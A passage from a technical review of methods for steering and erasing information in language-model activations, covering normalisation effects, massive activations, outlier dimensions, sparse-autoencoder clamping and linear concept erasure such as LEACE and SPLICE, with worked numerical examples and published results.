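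The training objective rewards interventions that are effective, faithful and minimal. An effective intervention scores the correct token above the wrong one at β = 1 and below it at β = −1. A faithful one keeps the probabilities of all tokens close to the unsteered model's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare distributions. A minimal one has a small sum of |α|. Rewarding a small sum pushes most of the scalars to zero, which leaves most of the network unchanged.

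Learning one scalar per token and layer at one site requires 912 scalars for a 19-token prompt in the 48-layer GPT2-XL. Learning a vector to add at each of the same places requires 1,459,200 numbers. On the smaller GPT-2, scalars and vectors traded off effectiveness and faithfulness about equally well, and the scalars needed far fewer active parameters. In another test, however, the vectors flipped answers more reliably. On a scale where 0 means that every answer flips, the vectors scored −0.12 on new prompts and the scalars −1.57. Both did badly on prompts with different wording, where the vectors scored −2.16 and the scalars −2.66.

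Stoehr and colleagues also made the scalars depend on context, by setting α to the dot product of a learned vector and the activation scaled to length 1. This version scored −0.30 on new prompts and −2.10 on prompts with different wording, and it doesn't require prompts to have the same length. The largest models tested had about 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were artificial.

Halving a whole vector in the residual stream hardly changes what the next block receives, because that block normalises its input. But everything that later blocks add is then twice as large relative to what was already there.

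### Zero is not a neutral value

Normalisation causes more trouble when only one dimension shrinks. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square, which for (8, 1, 1, 1) is √(67/4), or 4.09. Setting the first entry to zero lowers the root mean square to √(3/4), or 0.87, so the other three entries come out about 4.7 times larger even though they were not edited.

| Change to the first entry | Vector | After normalisation |
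|---|---|---|
| None | (8, 1, 1, 1) | (1.95, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24) |
| Halve it | (4, 1, 1, 1) | (1.84, 0.46, 0.46, 0.46) |
| Set it to zero | (0, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 1.15, 1.15, 1.15) |
| Set it to its average, say 7.8 | (7.8, 1, 1, 1) | (1.95, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

Halving is unusual because the targeted entry falls by only 6 per cent after normalisation, while the entries that were meant to stay the same nearly double.

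If the deleted dimensions account for a share s of the vector's squared length, the remaining ones grow by a factor of 1/√(1 − s). In a vector with 4,096 dimensions, an ordinary dimension accounts for about 1/4,096 of the squared length, so deleting it enlarges the rest by about 0.01 per cent. The effect is serious only when the deleted dimensions account for a large share of the squared length.

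Restoring the vector's length after the deletion doesn't help. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, rescales each activation to its original length after adding a steering vector, to limit distortion in later layers. Doing the same here would turn (0, 1, 1, 1) into (0, 4.7, 4.7, 4.7). Both vectors normalise to the same result, and rescaling would also leave the enlarged entries in the residual stream.

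### A few dimensions that models depend on

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found early evidence that a model can depend heavily on a few dimensions. BERT is a model that fills in missing words, and its base version has 12 layers and 768 dimensions. They deleted dimensions 308 and 381 from the output of every layer. The model's loss on held-out text rose from 2.30 to 4.53, whereas deleting random pairs raised it only to 2.31. For versions fine-tuned on particular tasks, the score on judging sentence similarity fell from 88.8 to 44.7, and other scores fell by 9 to 32 points.

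Deleting the two dimensions before fine-tuning lowered the final scores by only 0.7 to 2.9 points, so the tasks did not need information that only those dimensions could hold. Most of the damage came from deleting them after the weights had been trained with them present. The same applies to steering, where the weights stay fixed.

Later work distinguished outlier dimensions, which are large for most tokens, from massive activations, which are single numbers (one coordinate at one token) and are far larger and rarer. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, count a number as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. With a short sentence as input, LLaMA2-7B's residual stream at one layer contains about 40,000 numbers, of which at most four are massive. These occur in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and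 at the first full stop or line break. The largest is above 2,600, while the median is 0.2. Neither dimension is among the ten outlier dimensions the researchers found in the same model.

### Zero or the mean?

Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear. LLaMA2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) rose from 5.47 to infinity, and its average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no effect. When they instead set the massive activations to their average over 100 other texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94 per cent.

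Both replacements delete the same information, because each puts a constant where there was a variable, and they differ only in the constant. Losing information about the input therefore can't explain the collapse under zeroing. There was little such information to lose, since the largest activation varied little across texts, with a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. It works like a bias, a fixed number that the rest of the network depends on.

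The fixed number mainly affects attention, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. When a few huge coordinates dominate a token's vector, normalisation shrinks everything else in it, and the result is nearly the same whatever the token was. The token's key is then nearly constant too, and many heads give most of their attention by default to this token, called an attention sink. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) removed what the first feed-forward block of LLaMA3-8B adds to the first token, which prevented the massive activations from forming. The share of heads using that token as a sink fell from 85–100 per cent to zero. A head that attends to the sink adds almost nothing to the residual stream, because the sink's value vector is close to zero. Without a sink, the same head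 has to mix in content from other tokens.

Suppression can use the mean as its resting point instead of zero:

h′ᵢ = μᵢ + mᵢ(hᵢ − μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the average of dimension i. A factor of 0 now gives the mean, and a factor of 0.5 halves the distance to it. The formula shrinks the variation in a dimension and keeps its usual level.

If a dimension's value is replaced with an average, the average has to come from comparable tokens. Suppose a dimension is 2,557 at the first token of a text and close to zero at the other 4,095. Its average over the text is about 0.6, so replacing the first value with that average would be little better than zeroing it. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* by computing separate averages for the first token and for later ones. Even then, replacing a dimension with its mean is harmless only when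 the dimension hardly varies. If it carries information about the input, setting it to either the mean or zero destroys that information.

### When massive activations can be removed harmlessly

The collapse in LLaMA2 is not universal. Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment on 17 models that have massive activations. A selection of their perplexities on Wikipedia text shows how widely the models differ:

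| Model | Unedited | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

Setting the massive activations to their mean left all seven models at their unedited perplexity, to two decimal places. Zeroing them ruins one of the two Gemma-2 models but barely affects the other. Owen and colleagues found only a weak predictor of this difference. Zeroing tends to do more damage to models whose massive activations rise abruptly in the first layers, stay flat and then drop abruptly, but there are exceptions, so each model has to be tested.

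A model can also be trained without developing massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in their normalisation. The standard version had a largest activation of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1. Adding a second normalisation at the end of each block reduced the largest activation to 520, with a perplexity of 9.8. Replacing normalisation with a function that squashes each coordinate separately reduced it to 153, with a perplexity of 10.0. Attention sinks still formed in both alternative versions, but through other mechanisms. Massive activations are therefore a by-product of one design, though a model trained with that design may still depend on them.

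Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, deleted dimensions more selectively. They changed only the input to the attention blocks, and only for the token with the massive activations, where they set to zero the dimensions with the largest learned normalisation weights. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 64.4 per cent with no dimensions deleted, 64.9 with a tenth deleted, 64.6 with seven-tenths deleted and 37.9 with all of them deleted. The gains are not much larger than the variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude that most of this token's dimensions are dispensable in the attention input.

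The choice of dimensions is crucial. Masks that deleted random dimensions, or those with the largest values, did substantial damage. Training again made up for a lot. When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the model with the full mask already in place, the average was 62.2 per cent instead of 37.9.

### Outlier dimensions in the last layer

Massive activations usually disappear before the end of the network. The last layer has a different kind of outlier dimension, whose effect on the output is direct enough to trace. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied these dimensions in eight models. They had each model predict the next token for 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words. They ranked all the last-layer values by size and counted a dimension as an outlier if its median value fell in the top 1 per cent. Between 4 and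 38 dimensions per model qualified, out of 3,584 to 5,120, and the researchers set these to zero.

| Model | Dimensions zeroed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Different tokens predicted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 → 11,233 |
| Stable LM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 → 1,821 |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 → 13,320 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 → 11,116 |
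| Llama-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 → 12,030 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 → 7,098 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 → 8,539 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 → 9,026 |

Zeroing 38 selected dimensions, less than 1 per cent of the layer, lowered Qwen-14B's accuracy by nearly 18 points. Zeroing equal numbers of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

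In most of the models, the edit led to a wider range of predicted tokens (last column), because the outlier dimensions normally raise the scores of very common words. A token's score is the dot product of the last activation with that token's row of the unembedding matrix, so it is the sum of a part from the outlier dimensions and a part from the rest. When Pythia-12B predicts a common word such as "the", the 36 outlier dimensions contribute around 5 points to its score, about as much as the other 5,084 dimensions together. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, removing 5 points cuts a word's probability relative to an unaffected word by a factor of about 150.

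The outlier dimensions boost frequent words regardless of context, and the rest of the layer overrides that boost when necessary. In passages where Pythia-12B predicts "States", Macocco and colleagues found that the outlier dimensions still added about 5 points to "the", but the other dimensions favoured "States" by more. With only the outlier dimensions left, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and was right 4.7 per cent of the time.

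Five of the eight models fit this account. In Gemma-9B and OPT-13B, the contributions of the outlier dimensions nearly cancel out, which would explain why deleting them does so little harm. Stable LM-12B's result remains unexplained, because it lost 19 points of accuracy but predicted fewer distinct tokens instead of more.

A missing constant is a better explanation for these losses than the enlargement effect of normalisation, which can't explain them because the dimensions that feed directly into the scores come after the final normalisation. If a missing constant is the cause, setting the dimensions to their means should do much less damage than zeroing them, but the experiment tested only zeroing.

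Ranking dimensions for suppression by the raw difference between two sets of examples can select an outlier dimension that has little to do with the behaviour, because even a small relative change in a very large coordinate is large in absolute terms. Dividing each difference by the dimension's standard deviation reduces this risk.

### Suppressing learned features instead

If few concepts line up with single coordinates, one can look for better directions first and suppress those. This is what sparse autoencoders make possible. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, give the standard definition. An encoder turns the activation h into a long list of feature strengths z, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

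z = ReLU(W_E h + b_E)

ĥ = W_D z + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column dⱼ of the decoder matrix W_D is the direction of one feature, scaled to length 1. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣzⱼ, which penalises both reconstruction error and the total strength of the features. The autoencoders in the study had about 16,000 features, of which roughly 50 to 820 were active for a typical token, depending on the version.

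Clamping feature j to zero means setting zⱼ to zero before decoding, which gives

h′ = ĥ − zⱼdⱼ

This version has a hidden cost. It replaces the activation with the autoencoder's imperfect copy, and so throws away the error e = h − ĥ. It does this for every token, including those where feature j was inactive and there was nothing to suppress. Adding the error back solves the problem:

h′ = ĥ − zⱼdⱼ + e = h − zⱼdⱼ

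The edit now subtracts only the feature's contribution, so the activation doesn't change when the feature is inactive. For partial suppression with a factor m, it subtracts (1 − m)zⱼdⱼ.

If the autoencoder represents the earlier activation (3, 4) as 3 units of a feature along (0.8, 0.6) plus 2 units of another along (0, 1), with no offset, the copy is (2.4, 3.8) and the error is (0.6, 0.2). Clamping the first feature to zero gives (0, 2) without the error and (0.6, 2.2) with it. Projecting out the first feature's direction would remove all 4.8 units along it, while clamping removes only the 3 units that the autoencoder assigns to the feature. The remaining 1.8 units come from the second feature, which points partly the same way, and from the error. Clamping is therefore more selective than projection, but a linear classifier reading along that direction would still detect the remaining units.

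Keeping the error can also keep part of the target, because the penalty λ makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. If an activation consists of a single feature with true strength a, training minimises (a − z)² + λz, which gives z = a − λ/2. Clamping therefore subtracts only a − λ/2 and leaves λ/2 in the error. A stronger penalty makes the active features fewer and easier to inspect, but leaves more of each one behind. The enlargement effect also applies here, since clamping with the error kept shortens the example vector from 5 to 2.3, and normalisation then makes whatever remains about 2.2 times larger.

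Choosing the right feature is a separate difficulty. Wang and colleagues trained 90 autoencoders on three models and measured how well a language model could describe their features and how well the features steered. They tested features by turning them up, not down. The rank correlation between the two measures was only about 0.3. It was 0.54 for the autoencoders with the fewest active features and about zero or negative for those with the most. Many features barely changed the next-token probabilities even when amplified.

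Xie's examples also come from adding features. In Gemma-2-9B, one feature labelled as related to JSON, a data format, produced valid JSON in 44 per cent of responses, and another with a similar label never did. A difference-in-means vector produced it in 98 per cent. Two features whose labels had no obvious connection with lower case, one of them apparently about audio, produced all-lower-case answers in more than 90 per cent of cases. Someone searching the labels for a way to suppress lower-case writing would have missed both.

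Results from amplification only partly apply to suppression. Adding a feature at every step can force it into contexts where it doesn't belong, and in Xie's experiments this led to answers that repeated a single word. Clamping can't force a feature in this way, because it never subtracts more of the feature than the autoencoder finds in the activation. But it also removes the feature from any other ability that uses it, and neither study measures how much this impairs those abilities.

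## What does a projection remove besides its target?

Projecting out a direction deletes one number, the activation's component along that direction. This affects every later part of the model that used that number, for whatever purpose.

The part of the activation that lies along a unit vector u is (u·h)u. Subtracting it gives

h′ = h − (u·h)u

Of all the vectors with no component along u, this one is closest to h. But a short move can still have a large effect. A later component that reads the activation with weights w computes w·h before the edit, and afterwards

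w·h′ = w·h − (w·u)(u·h)

Projecting a unit direction u out of an activation h changes the reading along another direction w by the overlap between w and u, multiplied by the amount of u in h. If u = (1, 0), h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the projection lowers the reading from 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 to 0.8.

Much of this loss is avoidable. Suppose the component along u averages 1.5 on ordinary text, so that only 0.5 of the 2 units is specific to this input. Removing only the deviation from the mean,

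h′ = h − (u·h − 1.5)u

gives (1.5, 1) and a reading of 1.7. As with LLaMA2's massive activations, the mean does less damage than zero because the later weights adapted to it during training. The remaining loss of 0.3 comes from the information itself, and its size depends on which direction one deletes.

### Deleting one classifier after another

An obvious direction to project out is the one that a linear classifier uses to detect the concept. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from 2020, trains such a classifier, projects out its weight vector, and repeats both steps on the projected activations until a new classifier does no better than guessing. This can take dozens of rounds, and each round removes more of the activation.

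Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, trace the problem to the classifier, which they prove can give weight to features of an unrelated task even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. A small numerical version of their gender and profession example shows the mechanism. The first coordinate of an activation encodes a person's profession and the second encodes their gender. Two men are at (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and two women are at (−1, −1) and (1, −3).

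The sign of the second coordinate always identifies gender, but common training objectives favour the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest examples. A boundary based on gender alone is only 1 unit from (1, 1) and (−1, −1). If the classifier uses the direction (0.71, 0.71) instead, all four people are 1.41 units from the boundary. So the widest-margin classifier gives profession as much weight as gender, although the two are uncorrelated in this data.

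| (profession, gender) | After one round of INLP | After two rounds | After deleting only the gender coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| (1, −3) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

INLP's first round maps two people with different professions to the same point. It also leaves a gender difference between the other two, so INLP runs a second round that deletes all remaining information. Deleting the gender coordinate would have taken one step and preserved all the profession information.

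The process is slower with thousands of dimensions, but Kumar and colleagues prove that each round shrinks the activation as long as the new classifier finds a new direction, and that enough rounds can reduce it to zero. Their proof assumes that the concept and the task occupy separate coordinates. Real activations rarely separate this way, but the assumption favours INLP because it makes it possible to remove the concept without affecting the task.

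Kumar and colleagues also tested INLP on four datasets, covering inference between sentences, sentiment, mentions in tweets and a synthetic task. The more strongly the concept correlated with the task, the more of the task's features INLP removed, until the task classifier was guessing at random. When they started from a classifier that did not use the concept, INLP either made it use the concept or lowered its accuracy.

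### The smallest edit that hides a concept from linear classifiers

In the example, the men average (0, 2) and the women (0, −2), so the difference in means lies along the gender coordinate. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can predict a concept from the activations better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean. They call this property linear guardedness.

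The proof uses the fact that, for the usual convex losses, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least as high as its loss at the class mean. So if all classes share one mean, the classifier can't beat a constant guess. If the means differ, some linear classifier does better, because a small step away from the constant guess lowers the loss.

Equal means are in turn equivalent to zero covariance between the activation and the class labels, because

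Cov(hᵢ, zⱼ) = P(class j) × (mean of hᵢ in class j − overall mean of hᵢ)

where zⱼ is 1 for members of class j and 0 for everyone else.

If we apply a linear map P to the activations and add a constant, the covariance of the result with the labels is PΣ_hz, where Σ_hz is the matrix of covariances between activation dimensions and labels. This is zero only if P sends every column of Σ_hz to zero. That condition determines what the kernel, the subspace that P deletes, must contain, but it doesn't determine the range, so there are many ways to erase the same concept.

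The simplest is an orthogonal projection, which moves each activation at right angles to the subspace it keeps. With two classes, this amounts to projecting out the difference-in-means vector. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) extends the idea to any number of classes. LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", instead chooses the range that moves the activations as little as possible, in mean squared distance. It has five steps:

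1. Subtract the mean activation μ.
2. Whiten, by multiplying by W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Every direction now has a variance of 1, and directions at right angles are uncorrelated.
3. Project orthogonally, deleting the subspace spanned by the columns of WΣ_hz.
4. Undo the whitening, by multiplying by Σ^(1/2).
5. Add the mean back.

In one formula,

h′ = h − W⁻¹QW(h − μ)

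where Q is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_hz. (If some directions have no variance, a pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse.) The same map turns out to be optimal however one weights the dimensions when measuring distance.

Belrose and colleagues give an example in which h₁ and the concept z are independent, each either 1 or −1, and h₂ = h₁ + z. Only h₂ covaries with z, so the orthogonal projection sets it to zero, and (1, 2) becomes (1, 0). LEACE whitens (1, 2) to (0.45, 1.34), projects that to (0.89, 0.45) and reverses the whitening to get (1, 1). In general, it replaces h₂ with h₁, which removes z but keeps the part of h₂ that came from h₁. The mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 for the orthogonal projection.

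Applying LEACE a second time changes nothing, so it is still a projection. But it is an oblique one, which moves activations at a slant to the subspace it keeps. With two classes the formula reduces to

h′ = h − (a·(h − μ) / a·δ) δ, with a = Σ⁻¹δ

where δ is the difference in means. Orthogonal projection uses δ both to measure how much of the concept is present and to remove it. LEACE removes along δ but measures along a, which is the direction of the best least-squares predictor of the concept. In the example, δ = (0, 2) and a = (−2, 2), so a·h is 2(h₂ − h₁), which is exactly 2z. The part of h₂ that came from h₁ cancels out of the measurement, and LEACE leaves it in place.

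A projection can remove its target with little effect on other tasks. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the final layer of BERT on a set of short biographies by deleting a single dimension. A classifier that predicts people's professions from this layer was right 79.3 per cent of the time before the edit and 77.3 per cent after it. The gap between its hit rates for men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

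### Erasing part of speech

Concepts with more classes take up more dimensions. Belrose and colleagues also erased part of speech (18 classes, such as noun and verb) from BERT, one layer at a time, and measured how well the model still filled in missing words. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, yet classifiers could still detect part of speech better than chance. LEACE deleted 17, one fewer than the number of classes, because the last label follows from the others.

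The damage to BERT's predictions also peaked at different layers. It was greatest at layer 6 with INLP, while with LEACE it was mild until layer 8 and greatest at layer 11. INLP deletes nearly half of the dimensions, so its damage is hard to attribute to the loss of part-of-speech information. The LEACE result is therefore the better guide to where BERT relies on that information.

Later layers might recover the concept from what remains, so Belrose and colleagues also erased it from every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE to the first layer and apply it, then fit each later layer's edit to the activations produced with the earlier edits in place. INLP is unsuitable for this because its damage accumulates across layers until the model outputs gibberish.

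Belrose and colleagues tested seven language models. They edited the input to each transformer layer just after normalisation, fitting the edits on about 4 million tokens and testing them on another 4 million. As a control, they deleted random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. The table shows the loss for five of the models, in bits per byte of text. The last column gives the loss from predicting each token by its overall frequency.

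| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

SAL and LEACE both delete the directions that covary with part of speech, but SAL does far more damage. Much of its effect must therefore come from how it treats everything else, including the mean, which it does not restore. Testing only SAL would have led to an overestimate of how much these models depend on part of speech.

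The LEACE figures may be overestimates too. After scrubbing, Pythia-12B predicts text worse than token frequencies alone would. Missing information is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because token frequencies use no information about the context. The model's fixed weights probably also respond badly to activations unlike those in training. The random control doesn't rule this out. A random subspace of 17 dimensions out of 4,096 holds about 0.4 per cent of the variance on average, and the directions that separate nouns from verbs probably hold much more. The control therefore shows that the number of deleted dimensions is not the cause, but the size of the edit might be.

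Oblique projection can also lengthen a vector, which orthogonal projection cannot. In the example with h₂ = h₁ + z, LEACE turns (1, 0) into (1, 1). In early scrubbing runs, this growth compounded at certain layers until the model produced invalid numbers, which never happened with SAL. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending the oblique and orthogonal projection matrices just enough to stop the total variance from growing. The blend still erases the concept because both matrices send its covariance with the activations to zero.

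### Protecting a correlated task

Deleting the difference in means worked well in the four-person example because gender and profession were uncorrelated. Suppose instead that each coordinate is 1 or −1 and that the two match in 90 per cent of the data. The men then average 0.8 on the profession coordinate and the women −0.8, so the difference in means is (1.6, 2). This vector points partly along profession, so deleting it also removes some of the profession signal.

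Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, measured how much information about profession is lost when gender is erased from a version of BERT trained to recognise professors from their biographies. They selected the data so that the labels "professor" and "male" matched in 90 per cent of cases, then erased gender with two methods, LEACE and SAL. LEACE left 7 per cent of the squared length of the covariance vector between the activations and the profession label, and SAL left 0.1 per cent.

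Their own method, SPLICE (some later work calls it SPLINCE), adds a second condition to the one that LEACE satisfies:

PΣ_hz = 0 and PΣ_hy = Σ_hy

where y is the label of the task to protect. The first condition puts the concept's covariance into the kernel, and the second puts the task's covariance into the range. SPLICE uses whatever freedom remains to keep the activations close to where they were. Like LEACE, it whitens, projects and undoes the whitening.

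Here is what the three methods do to two kinds of people in the correlated example. (For people in the other profession, the results are the same with the signs reversed.)

| (profession, gender) | Share of data | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 45% | (0.12, −0.10) | (0.20, 0) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| (1, −1) | 5% | (1.10, −0.88) | (1.80, 0) | (5.00, 4.00) |

Suppose a later component reads profession from the first coordinate. For people in profession 1, its average reading is 1 before the edit, 0.22 after SAL, 0.36 after LEACE and 1 after SPLICE. SPLICE preserves only this average, since the reading drops to 0.56 for the common combination and rises to 5 for the rare one, whose activation grows in length from 1.4 to 6.4.

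Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, proved that if a linear map deletes one direction and leaves another unchanged, it must lengthen some vectors by a factor of at least

1 / √(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The factor is 1.25 when ρ is 0.6, 2.3 when it is 0.9 and 7.1 when it is 0.99. The bound relaxes if some of the unwanted direction may remain, as with soft projections such as conceptors.

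If the two directions lie on the same line, no linear map can separate them. Samanta and colleagues tested this case in small networks that compress 16 features into four dimensions and then reconstruct them. They gave two features, A and B, exactly opposite directions. Across 30 networks, deleting B's direction raised the mean squared error on A from 0.020 to 0.046, and LEACE raised it to 0.044. When the networks learned their own directions, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 5 per cent of runs by default, and in 48 per cent when the data made them least likely to occur together. Sharing a line is efficient for features that rarely occur together. These networks were tiny, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.

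### SPLICE in language models

Holstege and colleagues tested whether they could erase gender stereotypes from a language model while keeping facts about gender. They gave Llama models openings such as "The plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had one score for how strongly stereotypes link it to men (high for plumbers, low for nurses) and another for how strongly the word itself implies a man (high for "waiter", low for "waitress").

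The researchers fitted each projection to 219 professions and applied it to the last layer, without retraining anything. They then tested it on 101 other professions. Before the edits, a one-unit rise in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by between 3.6 and 4.0, depending on the model. All three methods brought this factor down to between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 would mean no effect. They differed much more on factual gender:

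| Model | Unedited | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

In Llama 3 8B, SPLICE preserved more of the model's use of factual gender than the other methods did, but not all of it. In both Llama 2 models, it increased that use by more than half. This is a side effect, even if stronger reliance on facts may be welcome here, because the method was meant to leave that reliance unchanged. One possible cause is that SPLICE amplifies rare combinations. The researchers chose test prompts in which the two scores were uncorrelated, so combinations that were rare in the training data were more common in the test.

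Editing several layers gave erratic results. In Llama 2 7B, the factor for factual gender was 15.7 without editing. It was 37.9 when Holstege and colleagues edited the last three layers with SPLICE, 15.1 when they edited the last five and 78.2 when they edited the last nine. With LEACE, it was about 14 for three or five layers and 26.1 for nine.

A second test asked the models which of two people a pronoun referred to, in sentences that either matched or contradicted stereotypes. SPLICE improved accuracy more than LEACE or SAL in two of the three models. Accuracy fell as SPLICE edited more layers of Llama 2 7B, perhaps because it had to preserve the covariance with 40 professions at once. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers. It prioritises preserving the covariance over keeping activations close to the originals, so it can distort them badly. It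 also protects only the task specified in advance.

### When the choice of range stops mattering

In the correlated example, all three methods keep the same information, the single number t = profession − 0.8 × gender. SAL turns each activation into t × (0.61, −0.49), LEACE into t × (1, 0) and SPLICE into t × (2.78, 2.22).

Holstege and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two projections have the same kernel, new linear classifiers trained on their outputs make identical predictions, provided the training uses no regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and has a unique best solution. The new weights compensate for the difference in range. With regularisation the predictions can differ, because a projection that shrinks the useful signal forces the classifier to use larger weights. Steering leaves the later weights fixed, so they can't compensate and the range matters.

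On the full set of biographies, which has 28 professions and their natural correlation with gender, the original profession classifier was 81.3 per cent accurate before erasure, 78.4 after SAL and 81.1 after either LEACE or SPLICE. Retrained classifiers scored between 81.4 and 81.7 per cent with all three methods, even though their training used regularisation. SPLICE had no real advantage over LEACE in either case, so its extra condition seems to help only when the concept and the task are strongly correlated.

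A projection can do harm through its kernel, the set of directions it removes. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, compared erasure methods on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the type of bird correlates with the background. Erasing the background with either LEACE or SPLICE reduced accuracy on the worst group, the combination of bird and background that the classifier handled least well, from 56.5 per cent to 13.7. The two methods also tied on two of the other three datasets, as one would expect if the classifiers were trained on the edited activations. On a set of tweets, however, both methods raised worst-group accuracy from 39.2 per cent to 50.5.

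Pont and Garth rearrange the activations before erasing anything. They measure how much harder the task becomes to predict when LEACE erases the concept, then train a transformation that reduces this interference while keeping the task predictable. With this step first, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 74.5 per cent after LEACE and 74.2 per cent after SPLICE. These results are for classifiers that use the final activations. Inside a language model, the next layer's weights are fitted to the original arrangement, so rearranging the activations could itself cause damage.

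### Staying close to ordinary activations

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, start from the idea that natural activations occupy a small, structured region of the space, and that edits do less damage if they stay inside it. Their method edits each activation along its own direction. It trains a small nonlinear classifier to detect the concept and computes the gradient of the classifier's output at the activation. It then finds the activation's nearest neighbours among unedited activations, identifies the main directions in which they vary, and keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along those directions. It reduces the activation's component along the resulting direction, moving the activation by no more than a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbours. The method repeats these steps many times, retraining the classifier every eight rounds.

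Avitan and colleagues tested this on the middle layers of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased three concepts, sycophancy, gender and safety, giving 39 combinations of model and concept. Each concept had a related one that was supposed to survive. When they erased gender, for example, a new classifier still had to predict profession. LEACE alone kept the loss on the related concept to 1 percentage point or less in 38 of the 39 cases, but it erases only what linear classifiers can detect. MANCE also removed much of the nonlinear information that LEACE left behind, and adding it after LEACE kept the loss within the same limit in 38 cases.

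To test whether restricting the direction of movement helps, the researchers compared the fullest version of their method with one that could move activations in any direction. The restricted version met the 1-point limit in 33 cases and the unrestricted one in 20. But the unrestricted version also used the same step size for every activation, with no limit based on the activation's distance to its neighbours. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of restricting the direction from that of limiting the step size.

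Avitan and colleagues measured damage with newly trained classifiers, which can adapt to a changed arrangement of activations, unlike the model's own later layers. MANCE is also slow. Erasing gender took about eight minutes on one graphics processor, because the method searches for neighbours and recomputes their main directions for every activation in every round. LEACE takes only a few seconds to fit and then applies the same affine map to every activation.

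## How can one tell whether the targeted information is gone and caused the effect?

If a classifier can't detect a concept after an edit, the concept may be gone, or it may remain in a form that this classifier can't detect. If the model's output changes, the cause may be the edit's effect on the targeted concept or on something else. Checking whether the concept is gone and checking what changed the output require different tests.

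### Traces that linear classifiers miss

LEACE guarantees only that linear classifiers can't find the concept. Suppose men have the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and women have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE leaves every activation unchanged. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every man and −1 for every woman, so a classifier that can multiply them identifies gender perfectly.

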